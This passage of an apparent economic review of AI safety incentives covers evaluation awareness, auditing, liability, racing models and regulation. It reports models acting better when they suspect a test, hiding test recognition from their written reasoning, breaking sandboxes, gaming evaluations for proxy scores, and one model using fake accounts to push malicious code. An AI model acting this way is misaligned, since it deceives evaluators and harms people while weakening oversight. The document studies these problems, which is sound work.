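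Developers can mislead themselves in the same way. A firm that trains five versions of a model and releases the one with the best alignment score will tend to overestimate that version's alignment, even if everyone is honest. If the firm then runs fresh tests on that version, the new score will average 0.82, the correct value. Retesting protects the firm only from random error, because a model that behaves better than usual whenever it is tested will do so in the second set too.

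### What happens when a model suspects a test

This last kind of error is now common enough to affect what anyone can learn from a score. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test, though doing so doesn't necessarily change what a model does.

Anthropic tried to measure whether its models' awareness of being tested affected their behaviour. An automated investigator examined the models' internal activity during a behavioural audit, and a judge scored whether this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The post mainly objects that Anthropic gives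 little or no estimate of the size, or even the direction, of the effect on behaviour. If customers knew that suspicion of being tested raised a system's score by ten points, they could subtract them, but without an estimate they can only trust the score less.

Some of the scores look very good. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model) in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to rank them. The fall from 39% is far too large to be ordinary noise, but it could come from better training, models recognising the test more often, or both.

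In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

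The incident also shows that suspicion can make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this belief. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought the setting was simulated.

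If customers follow that advice, a bad result should count for more than a good one. If a model attacks people in a test, it will do so under some beliefs about its situation, which it could also hold in real use. Good behavior is much weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested.

According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found so much awareness of testing in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The post also reports that researchers studying a Mythos model's internal activity found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any trace of this in its written reasoning. Reading that reasoning is one of the main ways to catch a misbehaving agent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026),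 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that make this monitoring work are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Developers don't rely on scores alone. When it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" rather than "very low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. It had already warned in its *Risk Report* (2026) that awareness of testing might be more common than it believed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that such ratings are "a function of vibes", since the company gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment. But he thinks the method usually leads to good decisions, and he tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low. Outsiders largely have to trust the company's judgment, so a competitor whose true risk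 was lower would struggle to prove it.

### When a truthful certificate is not enough

An independent certifier could supply the missing proof. In theory, firms might seek certification voluntarily, through a process economists call unravelling. If firms could prove their quality for free, the best firm would do so, then the next best, to avoid being mistaken for the rest, and so on until customers assumed that any firm without proof had the lowest quality.

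Customers can penalize a firm for skipping a test only if they notice that the test is missing and draw the right conclusion. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). A customer who had never heard of AISI couldn't hold this against the model. AISI did test Mythos 5.2 before its release two months later, so the developer seems to decide whether such a test takes place.

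*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models a market where certificates are always truthful but only some users understand them. A credence good is one whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it, like much medical advice. Two firms each choose between a basic system and a more reliable one, which costs more to run and responds more slowly. All users notice the delay, but only those who understand the certificate recognize that the system is more reliable.

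Suppose the reliable system saves each user $6 in errors, costs the user $1 in delay and costs the firm an extra $1 to run. Ignoring the cost of developing it, a firm gains by offering it only if

(share of users who understand) × $6 > $1 + $1

so more than a third of users have to understand. Now add a development cost of $1 per user in the market, and suppose users are attached enough to their usual supplier that each firm earns $1.50 per user in the market when both sell the basic system. If half of users understand, a firm that switches to the reliable system earns only $0.85. Neither firm switches, although society would be $1.21 per user better off if one did. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap.

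If a certificate made the advantage clear to everyone, the firm would earn $2.13 before paying for the certificate, so it would buy one that cost less than 63 cents per user. A certificate in plain language could be worth more to the firm, and to society, than a more accurate one that only specialists can read.

Liability makes the basic system more expensive to sell, so its effect doesn't depend on what users understand. A minimum standard removes the basic system from the market. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable where errors are always costly, but too broad where some users would accept a cheaper, less reliable system.

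### Who pays the auditor

Zhang and colleagues assume that certificates are truthful, but an auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. Suppose the auditor would lose a $2 million contract if it failed the developer's system. If passing a misaligned system carries a 10% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the auditor $10 million in other business, leniency costs it an expected $1 million but saves the $2 million contract. The auditor becomes trustworthy if the developer can't dismiss it, or if exposure is likely or expensive enough.

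Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sometimes checked their work with a second measurement. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Random assignment and central payment may carry over to AI better than the checks, because a smokestack is easier to remeasure than a model that recognises when it is being tested.

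An honest auditor also needs enough access to find problems. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and check specific claims about its safety, such as that its monitors cover every internal use of its models and that they would detect an agent operating without permission. The first pilot is with OpenAI. Evaluators who can examine a company's records of ordinary internal use depend less on staged tests, which should reduce the error from models behaving differently when they suspect they are being tested.

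Rules could require some of this. According to Apollo Research (2026), the European Union's Code of Practice calls for rigorous evaluations that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, and for safety margins that allow for uncertainty in the results. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes plans to work with companies on shared practices that could later inform formal standards, though the institute isn't seeking to impose them.

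Audits of how a firm works internally could also change its incentives without improving any alignment test. The multiplier τ²/(τ² + σ²) applies because customers can't see what a firm invests. If an auditor credibly reported the investment itself, such as how many staff review agents' behaviour and whether managers act on their findings, customers could pay for its expected value directly. The two firms in the example could then each invest 0.5 again with the same noisy test. This works only if the auditor can distinguish useful spending from spending that just looks good in an audit. Otherwise firms will invest in whatever the auditor counts, much as they chase scores on a test.

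## What if one firm's misaligned system harms everyone?

A customer who trusts an audit will pay more for a better-aligned product, but has little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits strangers. If a misaligned system attacks other companies' computers or causes a wider disaster, most of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and some falls on the developer's rivals. Liability can make the developer take some of that harm into account, but a court can't collect more than the developer has.

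### A loss larger than the firm

Suppose a firm worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost other people $1 trillion, and could halve that risk for $1 billion. Halving the risk would save society an expected $5 billion, well over what it costs. But the firm can lose at most $50 billion, even if it is liable for all the harm. Halving the risk therefore saves the firm only an expected $250 million, so it doesn't spend the $1 billion.

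Higher damages wouldn't change the firm's decision, because it would already lose everything in a disaster. Liability would make alignment work profitable only for a firm worth more than $200 billion, so a large conglomerate may take precautions that a smaller developer skips.

The cap also affects which risks a firm works on. If the same $1 billion could lower the chance of a $50 billion accident by three percentage points, it would save both society and the firm $1.5 billion. The firm would spend the money on that rather than on the larger disaster, even though reducing the risk of the larger disaster would save society more than three times as much.

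A rival's misaligned system can also ruin the firm. If there is a 40% chance that this happens before the firm's own system can cause a disaster, the firm's precautions are worth 40% less to it. Society should apply the same discount if the first disaster leaves nothing for a second one to destroy. In that case, this part of the firm's reluctance to invest in alignment is not a market failure, as with the benchmark model's discount for losing to a better rival.

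Liability also has to fall on the right party. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, who uses an AI system to decide whether to take a step that could harm someone else. The professional can check the system's output at a cost. The developer can invest in making the system more accurate, but users can't see how much it invests.

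For example, suppose the step would do harm in 30% of cases and the system is right 90% of the time. If the system recommends going ahead, the chance of harm is still 4.5%. Raising its accuracy to 95% would roughly halve that chance, but unless the developer is liable for the harm, it has no reason to pay for an improvement that its customers can't observe.

Making the professional liable instead gives them the right incentives to check the output and to decide when to use the system. De Chiara and colleagues find that this is better only where checking is critical, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough to make checking unnecessary. They also find that improving people's ability to check can backfire, because the developer may respond by investing less in accuracy.

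Some developers accept liability voluntarily. Microsoft, for example, promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over what its AI software produces. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract users and commit the company to preventing infringement. Such promises work only for harms that a company can afford to compensate.

### Agents that work for their own score

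When an AI agent wastes a firm's resources on something its owner doesn't want, the firm loses money, which might limit the problem even if nobody can supervise the agent properly. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies how far market prices can limit this waste.

Each firm in the model gives its computing capacity to an AI agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming an evaluation. The agent's objective combines the firm's profit with a proxy score from the unauthorised task, which is worth nothing to the owner. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the higher the chance of a common loss that destroys part of every firm's output.

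Suppose all the agents divert more. Firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers at the current wage. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall until firms employ everyone again. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Because profit is part of the agents' objective, they divert less than they would have if wages had stayed the same.

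The common loss weakens this restraint because it reduces the firm's income but not the agent's proxy score. A coding agent, for example, gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the software's revenue. An agent that expects widespread diversion therefore has less to gain from useful work and diverts more itself. If a disaster reduced the proxy score by the same proportion as income, this feedback would disappear, although diversion would still put other firms at risk.

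In Pinter's main example, a common loss destroys 99% of output, and the same economy has three equilibria. The table describes them, with output measured before any loss and relative to an economy without diversion.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% |
| 35% | 83% | 92% |
| 87% | 99% | 66% |

The middle equilibrium, at 35% diversion, is unstable. If agents expect slightly more or less diversion than that, their choices push actual diversion even further in the same direction. That leaves one equilibrium with little diversion and another in which agents divert most of the capacity and disaster is almost certain.

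Wages do little to keep the economy in the good equilibrium. If the agents' objective shifted slightly towards the proxy score, the fall in wages would offset less than 2% of the extra diversion in the good equilibrium and about 14% in the bad one.

### When both outcomes are possible

If the chance of a common loss did not depend on diversion, there would be only one equilibrium. With the feedback, Pinter proves that there is still only one if

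ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) ÷ 4(1 − γ) < 1

Here ξ measures how quickly diversion raises the risk, 1 − ρ is the share of output that a common loss destroys, and A is each firm's capacity. A larger b₀ means the agent's reward for diverting more capacity falls more slowly. γ is the percentage by which output rises when useful AI work rises by 1%. In the example, the left side is about 1.7. A value above 1 allows several equilibria but doesn't guarantee them.

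The good and bad equilibria are both possible only if the agents' weight on the proxy score is also in a middle range. The weights here are scaled so that 100 is the point at which an agent starts to divert when no other agent does. In the example, agents divert nothing if the weight is below about 83, both equilibria are possible between 83 and 136, and only the bad one remains above 136. An economy in the bad equilibrium could therefore stay there until the weight fell below 83, so escaping it would take more alignment than avoiding it.

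To see which case is more realistic, Pinter asked four language models for plausible values in a population of 10,000 software firms. Their twelve central assessments all gave a single equilibrium, with agents diverting 1% to 7% of capacity and a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss. Feedback from shared risk added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion. The models also proposed 36 further scenarios, two of which had loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%, though still with one equilibrium. These results show that the bad equilibrium needs fairly extreme values, but not that such values are unlikely, because the inputs are language models' guesses and the models largely assumed the low diversion.

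### More checks or fewer chips

In an extension of the model, owners can invest in alignment by paying for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to earn credit for fake work. Firms would probably invest too little in verification, because each ignores how reducing the shared risk benefits others.

Pinter finds that firms may verify too much. A firm that verifies more expects to gain from extra useful work at the current wage. But when every firm does the same, they compete for workers and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable, and agents go back to some of their diversion. Without the shared risk of disaster, society would be better off if all firms verified slightly less. When firms do share that risk, more verification also makes a disaster less likely, and either effect can be larger.

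Moving money from computing capacity to verification avoids this problem. In Pinter's numerical example, each firm chooses 1.196 units of capacity, of which its agent diverts 0.443. Suppose all firms cut their capacity by 4.5% and spend the savings on verification. Useful AI work stays at about 0.75 units, so output and wages barely change. Diverted capacity falls by 12%, which accounts for the whole cut, and the chance of a common loss falls from 4.3% to 3.8%.

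Firms don't make this shift on their own. Each has already balanced the two kinds of spending, so a small shift costs it almost nothing. But the shift's benefit is a lower shared risk, and one small firm can't noticeably change that risk.

Firms in the basic model also buy more capacity than is best for society, because extra capacity raises wages and gives agents more to divert. In one example they choose 1 unit when 0.86 would be best. This can reverse in an economy with two industries. If device makers install more AI, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which makes useful work more rewarding for the software firms' agents. In Pinter's example, total diversion then falls. A tax on computing capacity could therefore help in one industry and hurt in another, although the same small tax on both industries raised welfare in all 27 variants of the example.

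### Two developers and a safety threshold

In Pinter's model, each firm is too small to affect the shared risk. But a leading AI developer can affect it a great deal, and its rivals can see roughly what it does and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two such firms, each choosing its development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed).

The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Firms that race always develop at full speed, while firms that pace stay on the threshold by developing at speed g.

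At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of α a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of β, which is smaller than α. Two firms that pace instead of racing therefore give up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) a year. The risk they avoid is the effective hazard. This is the constant yearly rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is with the actual hazard, which may grow as the firms move further ahead of safety. There are three regions:

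- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and firms can't sustain pacing.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

In an invented example, α is 40%, β is 20%, the discount rate is 30% and g is one half. The cutoffs are then 10% and 20% a year. The table shows the value of each outcome in years of a firm's current profit, assuming a constant hazard above the threshold.

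| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7 | 5.0 | Racing |
| 15% | 4.0 | 5.0 | Either |
| 25% | 2.9 | 5.0 | Pacing |

When the hazard is 15%, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. If its rival will race regardless, a leader that slows to the threshold gives up profit growth of 20% a year to avoid the hazard, which returns as soon as the rival overtakes it. When the hazard is 25%, avoiding it even briefly is worth the lost growth.

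The firms accept a 5% yearly chance of disaster because a disaster would cost them only their profits. If they also counted everyone else's losses, they would have more reason to pace.

A slowdown may also come too late. Firms already above the threshold still face the hazard while they pause for safety to catch up. In the 15% case, two equally capable firms pause only if that would take about a year or less, and otherwise they keep racing.

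Firms in this model don't choose g, so they can decide how fast to go but not how much to invest in alignment. We can still use the payoffs to work out what such an investment would be worth to them. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.6, pacing would be worth 5.6 to each firm instead of 5.0. A firm that paid for the improvement would get only half of the total gain, because its rival would benefit equally without paying. If both firms race, the improvement is worth nothing to either in this example, because they are above the threshold from the start and the hazard there is constant. A firm that expects a race therefore has no selfish reason to pay for safety research that would raise the threshold.

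Faster safety progress from elsewhere, such as publicly funded research, makes pacing easier to sustain. At g = 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 8% and 16%. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the firms' distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability.

### Capability that rivals can't see

Developers often have stronger systems in-house than the ones they sell. In a variant of the model, a firm's new system starts to earn money and becomes visible to its rival only after a fixed lag. Both firms pace until one sees that the other hasn't, and then both race forever. A firm that breaks the arrangement can therefore race unnoticed for the length of the lag, and by the time its rival responds, the rival can't catch up.

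*Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves that, if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, hidden capability matters only in the middle region. With the numbers above and a hazard of 15%, firms can sustain pacing with a detection lag of up to about three years. At 11%, the limit is about six months. Below 10%, firms won't pace however short the lag is, and above 20% they can sustain pacing whatever the lag.

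Firms that want to pace can gain by letting outsiders see their internal progress, for instance through evaluators who work inside the company. In the race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, publishing capabilities could raise the risk, but here firms can respond to what they see, so earlier disclosure makes cheating easier to deter. The variant also assumes that a system creates no risk until the firm deploys it, but an internal system that could escape or sabotage its developer's work would be dangerous during the lag too.

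### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how strongly each pressure drives firms to go faster. It models three developers that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. The race runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one firm destroys the value of all three, and a firm that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize.

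The calculation shows how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the shared hazard for a firm to accept the delay. This hazard is cumulative over the whole period and, when small, is close to the probability of catastrophe.

| Reason to avoid a month's delay | Reduction in hazard needed to offset it |
|---|---|
| Profits arrive later | 0.25% |
| Rivals bear part of the hazard | 0.50% |
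| A rival may win the prize | 7.5% |
| Total | 8.3% |

The three firms, deciding together, would accept a month's delay if it reduced the hazard by at least 0.25%, which is what they lose by waiting a month for their profits. A firm deciding alone counts only its own third of the damage, so it needs a reduction three times as large, 0.75%. The prize accounts for the rest of the reduction it needs, because a firm that arrives later is less likely to win it.

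Under all three pressures, the firms spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The limit that would maximise their joint payoff cuts that share to 0.06%. They then take 69 months to finish, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. Progress continues at such a low share largely because the firms' total computing power doubles every six months.

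The 7.5% comes from setting the strength of the contest to fit three other numbers, not from measuring how much firms want to win. Two of them, the 18 months and the 75%, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The third is the model's assumption that racing firms spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the total falls from 8.3% to 1.7%, and the prize accounts for only about 1%.

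The pressures also reinforce each other, because a firm that counts only a third of the hazard gives three times as much relative weight to every gain from speed, including a better chance of the prize. Removing the contest alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Keeping the contest but making each firm bear the full hazard from its own research lowers it to 33%. Averaged over the two orders in which the pressures can be removed, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap between racing and the joint optimum. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, so in that case the firms' disregard for each other's losses matters more than the prize.

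Making each firm liable for the other firms' losses could in principle lead it to take those losses into account, but no firm could pay after a catastrophe that destroyed them all. In the model, the three firms would also slow to the joint optimum if they all published their capability findings immediately, because each firm's research would then move all of them forward together and none could get ahead. In practice, firms publish late and keep some research private. Their findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

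Requiring more safety work still leaves a high risk of catastrophe if firms keep racing. If every firm must devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the racing firms raise their research share from 50% to 75% by taking computing power from customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%. With the same safety work and a joint limit on speed, it would be 4%.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and independent board committees. The accord sets no speed limit and no penalties, so in the model it can lower the risk but won't slow the race. But firms in the model earn no revenue from customers during the race. If audits led customers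 to prefer safer systems, as certificates can in the model by Zhang and colleagues, the accord might do more.

### The calls for pacing and Anthropic's delay

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

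Firms in the middle region of the two-firm model would make such statements sincerely, since they prefer pacing but will race if they expect their rivals to. Firms that race at an expected loss, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, would also be sincere. But critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect leading firms' profits, and a firm that wanted this protection might make the same statements, so a firm's actions are better evidence of its motives.

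On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

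When a single firm slows down, one would expect an effect much smaller than the delay itself. In the three-firm model, even if one firm cuts its research to the joint optimum of 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three firms.

The delay could have a larger effect if rivals took it as a sign that Anthropic would keep pacing as long as they did. In the two-firm model, a leader that expects pacing holds back while its rival catches up, and the two then advance together. Anthropic had the top-ranked model on the Artificial Analysis index in mid-November, so it gave up fairly little by waiting six weeks. Its rivals can't tell from this delay whether it would also hold back once one of them had caught up.

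## Which conclusions change when the assumptions change?

The models make different assumptions about the value of a lead, which affects how much a leading developer loses by delaying. They also differ on who is harmed when a system fails, whose system can cause a disaster, and what firms want. Because most of the models differ in several ways at once, we can see which assumption matters by changing one at a time in the same example, but not by comparing the models' results.

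### A fixed prize instead of a margin

In the benchmark example, an alignment level of a is worth $10a million to customers and costs $5a² million. When luck has σ = 10, two equal firms each choose a = 0.5, which is also the efficient level.

If the firm with the more valuable system wins a fixed prize, W, instead of its margin, alignment benefits a firm only by raising its chance of winning. When the firms' systems are equally valuable, raising a by 0.01 makes a system $100,000 more valuable and raises its chance of winning by 0.4 percentage points. The increase is worth 0.004W to the firm and costs it 0.1a, so each firm sets a at about 0.04W.

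A firm therefore invests 0.4 for a prize of $10 million, which is slightly too little, and 0.8 for a prize of $20 million, which is far too much. The efficient prize, about $12.5 million, is larger than the $8 million margin that the winner earns on average in the benchmark, because a firm that earns a margin also gains from improving a system that would have won anyway.

Luck and the number of firms also affect investment differently when the prize is fixed. In the benchmark, two evenly matched firms invest 0.5 each however large σ is. With a fixed prize of $10 million, halving σ to 5 doubles each firm's investment from 0.4 to 0.8, because a small improvement is then more likely to decide the contest. Adding a third firm lowers each firm's investment from 0.5 to 0.33 in the benchmark but leaves it at 0.4 with the fixed prize. Under the fixed prize, each firm is less likely to be near the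 front but has two rivals to overtake instead of one, and these effects cancel out. With ten firms, each invests 0.22 with the fixed prize and 0.1 in the benchmark.

These results assume that alignment helps a firm win. Suppose instead that the fastest firm gets the prize, and that each unit of alignment lowers a firm's score by 10 but saves it $5 million in accidents whether or not it wins. Without a prize, each firm invests in 0.5 units of alignment. A prize of $10 million reduces that to 0.1 units, and a prize above $12.5 million reduces it to zero.

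### Harm that falls on outsiders

With the margin back at its benchmark value, suppose that each unit of alignment in the winning system also prevents $4 million in losses to outsiders. Society then gains $14 million from each such unit. If both firms have to invest the same amount, the best level is 0.7, which is half of 14 divided by 10. The firms still choose 0.5 because neither customers nor the court makes them account for these losses. The shortfall costs society about $0.4 million.

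The calculation of society's best level still includes a discount for the chance that the work ends up in a losing system, which is right only if losing systems are harmless. A developer that loses its customers may keep using its system internally, where the system could still escape or help someone attack other companies. If alignment prevents the same loss to outsiders whether the system wins or loses, the best level rises to 0.9 and the cost of the shortfall rises to $1.6 million.

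A fixed prize of about $17.5 million for the more valuable system would lead each firm to invest 0.7. Making the winner pay for outsiders' losses could also do this, but it makes each unit of alignment worth 14 to the winner instead of 10, which strengthens the feedback that separates leaders from laggards. Equal investment then becomes unstable, and the firms drift towards investments of about 1.35 and 0.05. Total surplus is higher than when each firm invests 0.7, but the laggard wins about 3% of the time, with a system on which it has done almost no alignment work.

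### Do extra firms make a race safer or more dangerous?

Two models of reckless development reach opposite conclusions about the effect of adding competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including the economist Mattias Polborn, find that dividing an industry among more firms makes it more reckless. In Polborn's own earlier model, recklessness is worst with two rivals, and adding more makes everyone more careful.

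Each player in that model chooses x, how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, and a player wins with probability x^m divided by the sum of x^m over all players, where m again measures how decisive a lead is. But if any player's x exceeds an unknown threshold, the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone. The risk therefore depends only on the highest x. A player that chose a lower x would give up some chance of winning without reducing the risk, so in equilibrium all players choose the same x. The player that values winning most determines how low that x can be.

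A single developer would take no risk, because it wins anyway. With two or more developers, the first step beyond the others raises the risk by the same amount however many there are. The reward for that step shrinks as the number of rivals grows, because a small advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one.

In the race models, by contrast, the danger comes from the system that finishes first, which is why extra rivals make firms less careful. The next table changes only the assumption about which system creates the danger in Polborn's model. It sets m at 3 and the prize at a tenth of each player's loss from a catastrophe, and assumes that the risk rises in proportion to x.

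| Players | Catastrophe risk if the most reckless system decides | Catastrophe risk if only the winner's system can cause one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 15.4% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 19.7% |

The first column uses the safest equilibrium, though in that version everyone being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium. Polborn's formula gives slightly lower risks, 4.5% for five players and 2.6% for ten, because it accounts only for small increases in a player's recklessness. With many players, a player can gain from a large increase even when a small one brings no gain. When large increases are included, extra players still lower the risk, but by less, especially when a lead is decisive. At m = 30, going from two players to ten lowers the risk only from 42% to 34%, whereas the formula gives a fall to 21%.

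Polborn's result also requires a prize no larger than the loss from a catastrophe. Polborn considers this a mild condition, since almost nobody would accept even odds of winning a prize or dying. A firm's position is different because it can lose at most its own value. If the prize is worth four times the loss, adding a third player raises the risk from 50% to 53%, although with ten players it is 44%.

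Several AI developers now have systems in use, and any of these systems could cause an accident. That is closer to Polborn's assumption than to a race in which only the first system matters. But Polborn also assumes that all the systems share one hidden threshold. If each system carried a separate risk, the total risk could rise with the number of firms even if every firm became more careful.

Researchers could at least test how people respond by running Fernández Domingos and Han's race game with two, five and ten players. They could run each group size under two rules, one that lets the most reckless player wipe out everyone's points and one that lets only the winner do so.

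### When a weak safety standard backfires

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a minimum standard can do harm even if it is lower than the safety level firms already reach. In the paper's setup, a generalist builds a general-purpose model, then a specialist adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. The two firms share the revenue, which is proportional to the final level of safety. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

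Suppose the generalist and the specialist split revenue equally, and revenue equals the product's safety level. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to safety, so the product reaches 0.5 and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, the generalist can stop investing, because the specialist has to reach that level alone. Safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the generalist's profit rises to 0.2.

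The generalist would not have done this without the standard, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25 and the generalist would have lost revenue. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to exactly the required level. A standard below 0.375 changes nothing, because the generalist prefers the original arrangement.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard on the specialist alone lowers safety whenever costs have this form and both firms get a share of the revenue. Letting the firms renegotiate that share doesn't remove the problem. In their worked example, a standard of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49, and the generalist ends up with 88% of the revenue.

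A strict standard for the specialist raises safety. If the required level is 1 and the firms still split the revenue equally, the generalist adds 0.29, just enough to keep the specialist from giving up, and the specialist earns nothing. If the regulator also requires 0.5 from the generalist, each firm adds 0.5 and earns 0.25. The generalist would earn more, 0.41, if only the specialist were regulated, but compared with no regulation, both firms earn a third more and safety is twice as high. The firms couldn't get this result through a private agreement, because once the generalist had invested, the specialist would gain by adding less than it promised. The rule makes both promises credible, so firms might ask for it.

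The results also held when firms could invest in both performance and safety. Across nearly 50,000 simulated games, standards backfired when they were slightly below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist.

In Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their chatbot provider, a minimum standard never lowers total safety investment, whereas in the model by Laufer and colleagues it can. Tsoy attributes the difference to the latter model's simplified costs and its treatment of competition and bargaining. The formulas suggest a more specific reason, which is that Tsoy's firms already make up for whatever safety data the provider leaves out, so a standard below their own target gives the provider no new opportunity to cut back. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same amount of safety however safe the base model is, until a standard forces it to fill the gap,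 which allows the provider to cut back.

Which description fits better probably depends on the fault. A travel agency can filter out its chatbot's bad legal advice, and will filter more if the chatbot gives a lot of it. But the agency can't easily retrain a model that behaves well only when its inputs look like a test. Requirements for companies that deploy such a model would therefore do little unless the developer faced some too.

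### Which firm to subsidise

It seems natural to give cheap computing power to the most careful developer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that this can make a disaster more likely. Firms in their model buy computing power and divide it between performance, which raises their chance of winning, and safety. A firm's odds of avoiding a disaster are

A × (computing power spent on safety)^α ÷ (performance)^θ

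and performance is proportional to the computing power spent on it, raised to the power β. A large θ means that better systems are much harder to make safe, which is one way to describe a large alignment tax.

When firms are identical, more expensive computing power makes the outcome safer if θ is greater than α/β, and less safe if θ is smaller. For example, if α and β are both 1/2, the threshold is 1. If a firm with 9 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its odds fall to 6.4 to 1 when θ is 2 but rise to 10.7 to 1 when θ is 1/2. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that extra resources can raise or lower the risk, but in their model the direction depends on the number of firms.

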